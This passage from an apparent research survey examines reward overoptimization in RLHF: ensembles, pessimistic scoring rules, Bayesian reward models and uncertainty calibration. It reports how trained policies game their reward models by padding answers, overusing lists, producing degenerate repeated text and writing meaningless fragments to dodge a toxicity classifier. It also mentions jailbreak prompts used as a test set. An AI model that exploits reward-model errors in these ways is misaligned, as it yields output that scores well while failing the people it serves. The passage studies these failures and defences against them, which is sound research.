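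Four or five models did noticeably better than three in some runs, but the fifth added little. The gains persisted across different amounts of data, and with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the policy. Coste and colleagues left open whether the results would carry over to larger language models and other datasets. They also collected all feedback in advance, whereas developers often gather new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them, which fills some of the gaps that an ensemble is supposed to guard against.

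Running five reward models instead of one also takes about five times the memory and computation, a heavy burden when each is as large as the policy. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, instead gave a single network three separate scoring layers, known as heads, and took the lowest of the three scores. They used a 1.3-billion-parameter policy, a reward model of the same size and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model. Over a long PPO run, the three heads did about as well as three complete reward models, and both avoided the decline seen with a single model. The heads needed one pass over the comparisons, while the complete models got three. However, heads on one network share that network's errors. Averaging the weights of several reward models into one also saves computation, but it loses the disagreement between them.

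### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the mean, the worst case and the variance penalty all follow from a single expression. They replace a response's score with a probability distribution p over the scores it might deserve. For an ensemble, p gives each model's score equal probability. They then imagine an adversary who shifts probability toward the low scores, turning p into another distribution Q, and who pays for the shift in KL divergence. The response's effective reward is the lowest total that the adversary can reach:

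r̃ = min over Q of [E_Q(r) + β × KL(Q ‖ p)]

E_Q(r) is the average score under Q, and β is the price of moving probability. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to each Q(r) to zero, keeping the probabilities summing to one. This makes r + β log(Q(r)/p(r)) the same for every score, so

Q(r) = p(r) × e^(−r/β) / C, where C = E_p[e^(−r/β)]

From this, log(Q(r)/p(r)) = −r/β − log C. Averaging over Q and multiplying by β gives a KL cost of −E_Q(r) − β log C. The first part cancels the average score in the expression that the adversary minimises, which leaves

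r̃ = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)]

If β is very large, moving probability costs too much, Q stays equal to p, and r̃ is the mean. As β approaches zero, moving probability becomes free, the adversary puts everything on the lowest score, and r̃ is the worst case. In between, r̃ can be written as a series:

r̃ = mean − variance/(2β) + further terms

The next term depends on the distribution's skew, and later terms depend on finer details of its shape. For a Gaussian, all these terms are zero, so r̃ is exactly the uncertainty-weighted rule with λ = 1/(2β).

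For Response B at β = 1, the adversary raises the weight on the dissenting model from 20% to about 96%.

| β | A, exact formula | B, exact formula | B, variance formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.42 | 2.44 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.57 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | −0.84 | −13.62 |

B beats A only when β is above about 3.4. At β = 0.1 the variance formula gives B a score of −13.62, although no model scored it lower than −1.0. Hahami and colleagues point out that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a value. The formula fails here because B's scores are far from normally distributed.

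Choosing a rule therefore means assuming something about the reward model's errors. A developer who takes the mean assumes that they don't matter. One who takes the worst case assumes that the reward model could be wrong by any amount in a harmful direction, and discards every score but the lowest. The variance penalty suits errors that are roughly bell-shaped, and Hahami and colleagues suggest, from its success in practice, that the errors of ensembles are often close to that shape.

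The formula also suggests a value for λ, which Coste and colleagues had to choose by trial. By default, Hahami and colleagues use the same β to penalise the adversary as for the KL penalty in RLHF, so λ = 1/(2β), though they acknowledge that the two weights need not be equal. At the KL weight of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used, λ would be 50, at least a hundred times the values they reported. Hahami and colleagues think a freely chosen λ may be compensating for ensembles whose variance doesn't match their real errors. If so, using the theoretical value would require a much better estimate of uncertainty.

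Substituting r̃ into the formula for the optimal policy, with one β for both purposes, gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) / E_p[e^(−r/β)]

A policy trained on a single reward model multiplies a response's reference probability by e^(r/β). The cautious policy multiplies it by the harmonic mean of these factors across the ensemble, while a policy trained on the mean score uses their geometric mean. A harmonic mean is small whenever any of its inputs is small, so one low score can make a response unlikely.

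A plain Bayesian treatment rewards uncertainty instead of penalising it. If e^(r/β) stands for the probability that a response is the one wanted, averaging over the uncertain reward gives β log E_p[e^(r/β)], which is never below the mean reward. At β = 1, this gives B a score of 3.28, well above its mean of 2.6. The caution in Hahami and colleagues' formula comes from the adversary, which they introduce because optimization steers towards the reward model's errors.

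The paper is theoretical, with no experiments. It also argues that the variance formula is practical for small ensembles, despite the trouble with B, because five models provide too little information to estimate the finer features of a distribution. Even the variance has a typical error of about 71% when it is estimated from five scores. Hahami and colleagues divide by k − 1 instead of k when they compute the variance. With five models, this makes the penalty a quarter larger and lowers B from 0.98 to 0.57 at λ = 0.5.

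### When the disagreement is between people

Ensembles are meant to detect missing data, whereas Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, applied cautious scoring to disagreement in the human judgements. Siththaranjan and Laidlaw were at Berkeley and Hadfield-Menell had moved from there to MIT, making this a rare case of researchers from the Berkeley line of work applying risk aversion to chatbot data.

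They study hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is or which instructions they had. Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth −1 to the 80% who don't need it and +10 to the 20% who do. The average is +1.2, so the chatbot should mention it. But four out of five comparisons favour the response that leaves it out, so a standard reward model learns to score the mention lower.

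Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats another one picked at random. Borda count is also a voting rule, so annotators can have an incentive to misreport their preferences. They also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, however many there are, because a comparison records which response someone preferred but not how strongly.

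Their remedy is a reward model that gives each response a range of scores. In one version the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 is

Φ((μ_1 − μ_2) / √(σ_1² + σ_2²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A one-point lead gives a 92% chance of winning if both standard deviations are 0.5, and 64% if both are 2. The training data can reveal σ because a response that loses to some poor rivals and beats some excellent ones fits no single score. A second, categorical version outputs a probability for each of a row of evenly spaced scores, so it can represent people who split into two camps.

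The researchers tested both versions on a dataset from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, and the reward model's input did not show which criterion they had used. The researchers also paired a safe response with a harmful one for each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of these pairs in which the reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is the share of ordinary comparisons in which it agreed with the annotators about which response was more helpful.

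| Reward model | Trained on | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

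The risk-averse versions score a response at the bottom 1% of its range instead of the average. One of the prompts asked for an article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher average score than a refusal because it was more helpful, but it also had a wider range because the harmlessness annotators disliked such answers. Its bottom 1% was below the refusal's, so the risk-averse versions scored the refusal higher.

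All of the improvement comes from the risk aversion. When answers were scored by their average reward, both new models favoured harmful answers more often than the standard one. The categorical version's drop from 25.1% to 13.4% came with a two-point loss in helpfulness accuracy compared with the standard model. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these scores, so they did not test what would happen if optimization exploited weaknesses in them.

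The caution takes the same form as in IRD, but the uncertainty is different. As the researchers stress, their model does not represent a lack of data, and its ranges would remain wide wherever people disagree, even with unlimited comparisons. It would have no particular reason to give a wide range to a kind of response missing from its training data, the equivalent of lava in IRD.

Risk aversion toward disagreement between people also has the pot-of-gold problem. In the Pell Grant example, the lowest reward for mentioning the grant is the −1 from students who don't need it, so a risk-averse chatbot would also leave it out. Risk aversion therefore harms a minority that strongly needs a response, although it helps when the minority strongly objects to one.

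### Variants for newer training algorithms

Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from DeepSeek. It samples a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages a response.

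One bad score can therefore distort a whole group. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a prompt that asks for a brief, practical tip. A concise and useful response gets a score of 8. A wordy one full of bold type and buzzwords gets 20, which pulls the average of the four responses up to 9. The wordy response then gets an advantage of +1.66 and the useful one −0.15, so training discourages the useful response.

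Their reward model predicts a series of quantiles for each response, and the median serves as its score. The researchers then widen or narrow the range around the median until it contains the right reward for 90% of a set of examples they held back from training. This technique, conformal prediction, guarantees the 90% figure on average for new examples of the same kind. The width of the range measures the uncertainty, and they convert it into a noise variance for each response. Subtracting the group's average noise variance from the variance of its scores leaves an estimate of the signal, the real differences in quality. The new advantage is

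signal / (signal + noise_i) × (r_i − group average) / √signal

In the example, suppose the wordy response has a noise variance of 100 and the other three have 1 each. The variance of the scores is about 44 and the average noise variance is about 26, so the signal variance is about 18. The wordy response's advantage falls from 1.66 to about 0.40, but the useful response's advantage also falls, from −0.15 to about −0.22. The formula gives the unreliable score less weight but still uses the unweighted group average, which that score inflates.

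This mechanism is also not pessimism in the IRD sense, because it shrinks the advantage of an uncertain response toward zero whether its score is high or low. A response that the reward model rates badly on poor evidence therefore escapes most of its penalty. The conversion from width to noise also seems wrong. Pan and colleagues assume a normal distribution and divide the full width of the 90% range by 1.645, but that range spans 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the mean, so the noise variance comes out four times too large. If the average noise then exceeds the variance of the scores, the estimated signal falls to almost nothing and the policy learns very little from the group.

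Their experiments cover only the reward model. On three preference datasets, they compared more than a dozen methods by how well each predicted rewards on the half of the test examples where it was most certain. Their method came first on all three, explaining 54% of the variation on the hardest dataset against 53% for the nearest rival, and 98.5% against 95.5% on the easiest. The abstract says the method reduces reward hacking, but the paper leaves broader tests with reinforcement learning to future work. They also note that the ranges may become unreliable when the policy moves far from the examples used to calibrate them, which is when overoptimization occurs.

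Banerjee and Gopalan instead put the uncertainty into the KL penalty. They multiply each response's contribution to the drift, log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), by the variance of its scores across the ensemble. This increases the penalty for making a response more probable when the reward models disagree about it. They proved that under certain assumptions a closely related policy is no more likely than an ordinary one to end up worse than the starting model. One assumption is that the reward model's errors on different responses are independent, which seems doubtful because a network may overrate every long answer.

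In their simulation with 1,000 possible responses, the two methods achieved practically the same average true reward, 4.64, but the variance-weighted method's results varied about a third as much between runs. This advantage nearly disappeared when all responses were about equally uncertain, because weighting by uncertainty can only help if some responses are more uncertain than others.

Caution early in training may also not last. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that language models trained more conservatively on a fixed dataset hacked rewards more once they began learning from new responses. In that study, conservatism meant staying close to the reference policy, so the result is not direct evidence against ensembles.

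Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, presents a method for RLHF but tested it only in gridworlds and on simulated walking and hopping robots, not on language models. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with uncertainty:

score = μ / (1 + λ × (α × σ_m + β × σ_h))

Here μ is the average of five estimates of the action's long-term value and σ_m is their spread. σ_h is the spread of the rewards given by three simulated annotators, and α and β weight the two spreads. The score therefore combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which most of the other methods keep apart or do not distinguish.

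In a 10-by-10 grid, the agent could collect rewards from three trap cells that the designer did not want it to visit. Over the last 100 episodes it entered them 274 times, against about 4,290 for a standard method, a reduction of 93.6%. Its average reward was 1.23, against about 166. Singha explains that the low figure is intended, because the standard method earned its reward from the traps. But reaching the real goal gives a reward of 10, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent seldom got there either, perhaps because it was too cautious.

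Dividing by uncertainty would also cause trouble with a language model's reward scores, because it lowers positive values but raises negative ones. With a divisor of 2, an action worth −2 becomes worth −1, so among bad options the uncertain ones gain an advantage. Singha's proofs that the method behaves well assume that values are not negative. A reward model's zero is arbitrary, so whether the method penalised or favoured uncertain responses would depend on a constant that the training data do not determine.

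## Whether reward models know where they are wrong

The penalties described so far work only if the estimated uncertainty is high where the reward is wrong. Singha states this as a formal assumption that the error in the reward never exceeds some function of the uncertainty. High uncertainty where the reward is right does limited harm, since the policy only misses some good responses. But if the uncertainty is low where the reward is far too high, an overrated response stays at the top of the ranking, and optimization pushes the policy toward it.

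### Estimated uncertainty and actual error

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) tested the assumption before most of those penalties existed. Adam Gleave did the work as a Berkeley doctoral student interning at DeepMind. He and Geoffrey Irving wanted uncertainty estimates partly so that reinforcement learning could avoid uncertain rewards instead of relying on the KL penalty, and partly so that training would need fewer labeled comparisons. At five minutes each, 100,000 comparisons take one person about four years of full-time work.

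They trained on about 93,000 human comparisons of machine-written summaries. To build an ensemble, they copied a 417-million-parameter language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained all of each copy's parameters on its own random half of the comparisons.

If the ensemble's disagreement tracks missing knowledge, it should identify the comparisons most worth labelling. Gleave and Irving tested this by repeatedly drawing 16 unlabelled comparisons and choosing one to label, until they had 4,096 labels. They tried choosing the comparison with the most even predicted odds, the one on which the ensemble disagreed most, and the one that a randomly picked member scored highest. None of these rules did significantly better than choosing at random, although choosing by disagreement had helped in most of the robot and Atari tasks in the 2017 paper on human preferences.

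This could have happened even with good uncertainty estimates, for instance if all the comparisons were about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore measured the estimates directly. They trained one model on the full dataset and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth, then trained ensembles on part of the data with labels drawn from those probabilities. They ranked the comparisons by how far the ensemble's prediction was from the truth and by how much its members disagreed, and computed the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, disagreement explains only about 13% of the variation in the error ranking.

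The predicted probabilities were nevertheless well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence came true about 70% of the time. The two results are compatible because a model that gave every prediction 65% confidence and was right 65% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help identify which predictions were wrong.

Gleave and Irving blamed the fact that all the members began as the same pretrained language model and changed only slightly in fine-tuning. They saw a trade-off, because a reward model needs to stay close to the pretrained model to learn from so few labels, but an ensemble whose members all stay close has little diversity. They suggested pretraining several smaller language models instead of one large one, and guessed from the trend in their results that ensembles of thousands might also work. Their evidence comes from a single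 narrow task, summarisation, and from summaries that no policy had optimized against the ensemble.

### Agreement on familiar data

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google followed the suggestion about pretraining. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, with 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which set their initial parameters and the sample of web text they were trained on. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying helpfully in a conversation, and writing summaries that are consistent with their source.

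They analysed the results in terms of underspecification, a concept that several of them had helped to develop. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data like the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data, and which one the developer gets depends on chance. D'Amour and colleagues found this in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records, often by changing only the random seed.

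They contrast underspecification with structural failures, in which a model learns the wrong habit because it works on the training data. One skin cancer classifier relied heavily on the ink that doctors draw around lesions they suspect. The ink predicts cancer in the training images, so any model that fits them well will use it. An ensemble can expose underspecification because its members fail in different ways, but it doesn't help with a structural failure, where they all fail in the same way.

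The reward models were underspecified. On held-out summary comparisons, the 25 largest models agreed with people 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when each model scored the same 64 new summaries of a post, two models with different pretraining gave the top score to the same summary only 26% of the time. For two models that shared a pretraining run, the figure was 43%.

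The scores of the winning summaries roughly indicate where the errors came from. The reward model that picked them gave them 2.88 on average, models that shared its pretraining gave 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave 2.35. About 0.25 points of the picker's score therefore came from errors peculiar to its fine-tuning, and about 0.28 more came from errors due to its pretraining. An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning can't detect the pretraining errors. Comparing the three averages can't reveal an error common to all 25 models, because it is present in each average. When the researchers then trained a policy on one of the reward models, the models' rankings of the policy's output grew less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

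### A different zero for every prompt

Before combining the models, Eisenstein and colleagues had to deal with a less obvious version of the arbitrary-constant problem. If a reward model adds the same number to all its scores, subtracting its overall average corrects them. But people only compare two responses to the same prompt, so a reward model can add a different constant C(x) for each prompt x without changing any of its predictions.

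Suppose one of two reward models adds 4 to every score on cooking prompts and subtracts 4 on legal ones. If the two kinds of prompt are equally common, these shifts leave its overall average unchanged. But unless the models' scores differed by more than four points before the shifts, the lowest score always comes from the second model on cooking prompts and from the first on legal prompts. The worst-case rule therefore uses only one reward model for each kind of prompt. The variance penalty does even worse, because a cooking response on which the models agreed before the shift gets a variance of 4, while one that the first model had scored four points below the second gets a variance of zero.

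Eisenstein and colleagues fix this by adding a small term to the training loss for each compared pair:

0.01 × (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

Here y⁺ is the response people preferred and y⁻ is the other one. If their scores are 5 and 3, the term is 0.64. Subtracting 4 from both gives 1 and −1, which predict the same preference but make the term zero. Training therefore pushes every reward model to center the two scores on zero. Gleave and Irving had avoided the problem by measuring disagreement over predicted probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores.

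The term serves the same purpose as IRD's reference level. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got their best results when that level was the average behaviour on the training map. The midpoint of the compared responses is a similar choice and should have a similar effect. Under the worst-case rule, a response of ordinary quality for the training data scores about zero whatever the models disagree about, so it beats any response that even one model rates clearly below zero. The correction is less exact than IRD's because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could subtract the reference directly, whereas here each network's zero point has to generalise to prompts outside its training data.

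### What the ensembles gained

Eisenstein and colleagues compared a single reward model with two ensembles of five, one whose members shared a pretraining run and one whose members were pretrained separately. The table shows results for summaries chosen from 64 candidates, with each ensemble averaging its members' scores. The win rate is the share of posts for which a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to one from the original policy.

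| Size of each reward model | Single model | Shared pretraining | Separate pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

Separate pretraining gave roughly twice the gain of shared pretraining, which supports Gleave and Irving's explanation. But one model with 3 billion parameters did as well as five separately pretrained models with 770 million each (3.85 billion in total). A developer who has to pay for the pretraining could get about the same result by training one bigger model.

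Caution added very little, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it. With separate pretraining at the largest size, the mean won 90.0% of the time, against 89.5% for the mean minus one standard deviation and 88.3% for the lowest score. The cautious rules beat the mean only with the smallest models, and only slightly. Coste and colleagues had found a much larger benefit from caution when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues used comparisons made by people, which are also noisy, so label noise alone probably doesn't explain the difference. They also used bigger reward models and selected from at most 64 candidates, against 12,500 for Coste and colleagues.

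Reinforcement learning optimizes the reward more strongly, and there the ensembles sometimes failed. With an ensemble of the smallest reward models, even separately pretrained ones, the score that a larger reward model gave the summaries fell from −0.37 to −0.82 as the researchers cut the KL weight from 0.1 to 0.01. With a single reward model it fell from −0.40 to −1.78. Bigger ensembles with separate pretraining showed no such decline on this measure, but the larger model had learned from the same comparisons as the reward models and could share their errors. The researchers therefore asked another language model, PaLM 2, which had seen none of the comparisons, to judge the responses. By its judgement, the win rate fell as the policy drifted further.

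### Errors that every member shares

To see what the policies were exploiting, Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways in which their text had changed during reinforcement learning. They trained policies on the separately pretrained ensemble and on each of its members:

- **Helpful replies.** About 8% of the replies in the comparison data were lists, whether people had preferred them or not. After training, about half of the replies were lists, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members.
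- **Reddit summaries.** The summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest stretch they had in common with the original post. The summaries that people preferred were only slightly longer than the others.
- **Factually consistent summaries.** These became shorter and gave fewer numbers. A vague summary has fewer ways to contradict its source.

Averaging doesn't help here. Each member's score can be written as

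score_i = true reward + b + e_i

where b is the error common to all members and e_i is the member's own. Averaging five members cuts the variance of the e_i to a fifth, if they are independent, but leaves b untouched. The disagreement between members depends only on the e_i, so penalising it leaves b untouched too. A policy trained on the penalised score has less to gain from the individual errors and as much as ever to gain from the shared one.

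Length and copying look like mild cases of the surgical ink problem, since people slightly preferred longer summaries that copied more and every reward model learned this. The preference for lists is harder to explain, because lists were no more common among the preferred replies than among the rejected ones. It may come from something all five pretraining runs shared, such as the network design or the kind of web text, or from some other quality that tends to accompany lists.

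One-sided errors are especially likely to survive averaging. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies reward models that score unfinished reasoning by estimating how likely it is to lead to a correct answer. These models tended to overestimate that likelihood on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Part of the error arises because the estimate is specific to the policy that produced the training examples, and a different policy may finish the same reasoning better or worse. Ensemble members trained on the same old examples would all share this part of the error.

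### Lava and padded answers

IRD's candidates cover every lava weight consistent with the training map, whereas an ensemble contains only the reward functions that training happened to reach. The ensemble's members have different starting points, but they learn from the same comparisons by the same procedure, so they may well extrapolate beyond the data in the same direction.

Suppose the compared answers ran from 50 to 300 words, and people valued each extra word at 0.01 points. The comparisons don't show how people would value answers longer than 300 words. The table gives three reward functions that fit the comparisons equally well, and the scores that five trained reward models might produce.

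| Reward function | 300 words | 900 words |
|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | 3 | 9 |
| The trend stops at 300 words | 3 | 3 |
| The trend reverses at 300 words | 3 | −3 |
| Five trained reward models | 2.9 to 3.1 | 8.7 to 9.3 |

A planner that scores each answer by the lowest of the first three functions gives the 900-word answer −3 and chooses the shorter one. The ensemble's lowest score for the 900-word answer is 8.7, so the same rule hardly penalizes the padding and chooses that answer.

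The original IRD of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues would not pass this test either. Its rewards are weighted sums of features, so if length is one of the features, the function that continues the trend is a candidate and the one that bends is not. IRD would infer a positive weight for length and extend it to 900 words as confidently as the ensemble does. Lava is easier because it is a new feature, whereas padding is an extreme value of a familiar one. To be cautious about padding, IRD needs candidates that bend, so somebody has to decide in advance that rewards can bend. The researchers could list everything that mattered about a path in Lavaland, but nobody has such a list for text.

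IRD's other requirement, a known training environment, is easier to meet. For a reward model, the nearest equivalent is the set of comparisons, and the developer has all of them. An ensemble uses the comparisons only to train its members, while Bayesian reward models also use them to calculate what they leave undetermined about the reward.

### Calculating the uncertainty instead of sampling it

The last layer of a reward model works much like an IRD reward. The language model turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and the last layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.

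A Bayesian last layer keeps a posterior over these weights. The exact posterior is hard to compute, so researchers use the Laplace approximation. They find the most probable weights, measure how sharply the probability falls away from them in each direction, and replace the posterior with a bell curve of the same shape. The standard deviation of a response's reward is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

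The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses, and p is the predicted probability of the preference. λ sets how tightly the prior holds the weights near zero, and I is the identity matrix. If the paired embeddings never differed along some direction, that direction adds nothing to the sum, and the weight along it keeps its prior variance of 1/λ. IRD treats the lava weight the same way. The calculation doesn't depend on differences between training runs.

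If λ = 1 and the comparisons contribute 99 to H for length and nothing for a second feature that never varied in them, the standard deviation of the weight is 0.1 for length and 1 for the second feature. The uncertainty is then 0.1 for a response with one unit of length and 1 for a response with ten units, so the estimate grows as answers get longer.

The estimated reward grows with length along with its uncertainty. If the estimated weight for length is 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, then t units of length add 0.5t to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1t. Subtracting one standard deviation leaves 0.4t, so the longest answer still scores highest. Subtracting the variance gives 0.5t − 0.01t², which peaks at t = 25. In a linear reward model, a penalty on the standard deviation stops padding only if it is large enough to make any extra length undesirable, while a penalty on the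 variance always stops it eventually, though perhaps too late.

The method also treats the embedding as given. If the language model's embeddings of a padded answer and a thorough one are nearly identical, no posterior over the last layer can separate them.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, applied the approximation beyond the last layer. Their reward models used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. After training, they computed a bell-curve posterior over the corrections and used it to estimate how much each response's score would vary. They then subtracted k times either the standard deviation or the variance from the score.

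In one of their examples, a policy was trained with a long run of unpenalised reinforcement learning. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, it produced text that degenerated into "quality and quality and quality". The proxy reward model scored this text 7.1, while the gold model scored it −0.9.

Yang and colleagues, who included Coste, tested the penalties with best-of-n sampling in the same kind of gold-model experiment, using a reward model of 70 million parameters and up to 12,500 responses per prompt. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score fell once n was large enough. Both penalties improved it considerably, by similar amounts. The penalty also grew with n, as it should if stronger selection favours responses further from the training data. But best-of-n sampling can only choose among responses the original policy writes, so this was a gentler test than the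 reinforcement learning runs that produced the lists and the garbled text.

Ensembles also did much better than the ordinary reward model, and Yang and colleagues proposed a way to combine the two methods. They average the members' scores and calculate the variance of that average as the sum of the members' variances divided by the square of the number of members. Five members with a variance of 1 each would have a combined variance of 0.2. This is right only if their errors are independent; if the members shared all their errors, the combined variance would be 1. The formula also leaves out how much the members' scores differ, which is what an ensemble measures directly.

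*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) moves the inference from training to use. It proposes a reward model that infers a posterior over the reward from a few demonstrations in its input, so that one model can serve users with different preferences.

### Four methods compared

Most researchers tested a single uncertainty method and judged it by the policy that resulted. *RewardUQ* (2026), from ETH Zurich, compares four methods by the quality of the estimates themselves:

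- twenty small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model
- eight LoRA corrections to one language model
- a language model trained directly on comparisons, evaluated 20 times with random parts of its final embedding switched off
- a Bayesian last layer with the Laplace approximation

The ETH researchers started from language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They trained them on three sets of comparisons, with about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 examples, and tested them on RewardBench, a standard set of comparisons on chat, safety and reasoning. They used the two methods that train more than the last layer only on models with up to 4 billion parameters, because those methods take more compute.

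Each method gives every response a range of plausible rewards. A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. The researchers then combine accuracy and confidence into one score:

(confident and right) / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − (confident and wrong) / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

A reward model that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right scores 0.42 if it is confident about 40 of its correct answers and 2 of its mistakes. It also scores 0.42 if it is confident about 70 of its correct answers and 15 of its mistakes. The two models might be equally useful for choosing which comparisons to label, but the first protects far better against overoptimization, because an uncertainty penalty can do nothing about a confident mistake. The researchers acknowledge that the score involves trade-offs of this sort.

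No method was consistently best. The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the small scoring networks beat it on the 62,000-comparison dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from a model that others had already tuned on 26 million comparisons improved the results, most of all for the two methods that keep the language model frozen. Most earlier researchers had started from general-purpose models, and the ETH group thinks much of that work would have benefited from a different starting model. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the group attributes to overconfidence.

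Calibration was reasonable for all four methods. Predicted probabilities were typically within 0.10 of the observed frequencies on average, and the error for the ranges was below 0.04. The second figure counts only ranges that are too narrow, however, so a method that always answered "between 0 and 100%" would have an error of zero. *RewardUQ* also adopts the centring term from Eisenstein and colleagues and calls it crucial and often overlooked, so some of the disagreement reported in earlier work may have come from arbitrary constants. The study deliberately left out reinforcement learning to keep its many other influences from obscuring the comparison, so it doesn't measure how the ranges behave on responses that a policy has optimized to score well.

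### Inferring what a trained model is optimizing

The methods so far estimate what people want. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates what a trained language model is optimizing. It uses Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with demonstrations from the model itself. Because many rewards can explain the same behaviour, it infers a distribution over rewards.

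To check the inferred reward against a known objective, they trained small language models, with 70 million to about 1 billion parameters, to avoid text that an automatic classifier judged toxic. For each prompt they collected one continuation from the trained model and one from the original, and treated the trained model's as preferred. From these pairs they inferred a posterior over the weights of a linear reward, using the Bradley-Terry formula. They split the data into five rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next.

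The inferred reward separated toxic from harmless text well, and more so for larger models. The posterior also narrowed with every round, which Bou and colleagues present as evidence that the ambiguity was shrinking. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because under their formula and approximation, once the calculation has converged, a new round of data can only reduce the variance of each weight, even if the new data contradict the old. The posterior can therefore be narrow even when the inferred reward is wrong.

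The same caution applies to their most striking figure, a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's inferred reward and the text's distance from the training data. For a linear reward, the variance is a weighted sum of the squares of the text's features. Since the researchers had rescaled the features to have an average of zero, this sum is a kind of distance from the typical training text. The correlation confirms that the estimate rises for unfamiliar text, as the ensemble's estimate failed to do for lists, but it does not measure how well the estimate tracks error, as Gleave and Irving's correlation of 0.36 did.

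The most informative test was to retrain the original models with the inferred reward in place of the classifier. With the posterior from the first round, the policy hacked the reward, avoiding toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". With posteriors from the second round on, it wrote fluent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as that of a policy trained on the classifier itself. The wide posterior from the first round thus coincided with a reward that was unsafe to optimize. But Bou and colleagues used only the average of each posterior as the reward, so the uncertainty did not affect training, and the improvement came from more data.

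They cite *Inverse Reward Design* as a method that returns a single, possibly overconfident estimate, but it returns a posterior, as their own method does.

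## Staying close to familiar behaviour

Ensembles and Bayesian reward models estimate where the reward is uncertain, and they fail when every plausible reward model makes the same mistake. Developers can also be cautious without estimating uncertainty, by limiting how far the policy moves from behaviour they already know, as the KL penalty in standard RLHF does. This makes sense because reward models learn from comparisons of responses that existing language models wrote. If the reference policy is one of those models, the reward model has data about the responses it usually writes. Staying close to the reference policy is a less reliable way to stay close to the data when the comparisons came from a very different model.

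### What the KL penalty charges for

The formula for the optimal policy shows how much protection the penalty gives. Suppose one type of response makes up a small share q of the reference policy's output and scores Δ points higher than all other responses. After training, the odds of that type are about q × e^(Δ/β). At β = 0.1, a type that the reference policy produces once in a thousand responses needs a lead of about 0.7 points to become as common as all other responses together. A type produced once in a billion responses needs about 2.1 points. Making a response a million times rarer therefore only triples the reward-model error needed for it to become that common.

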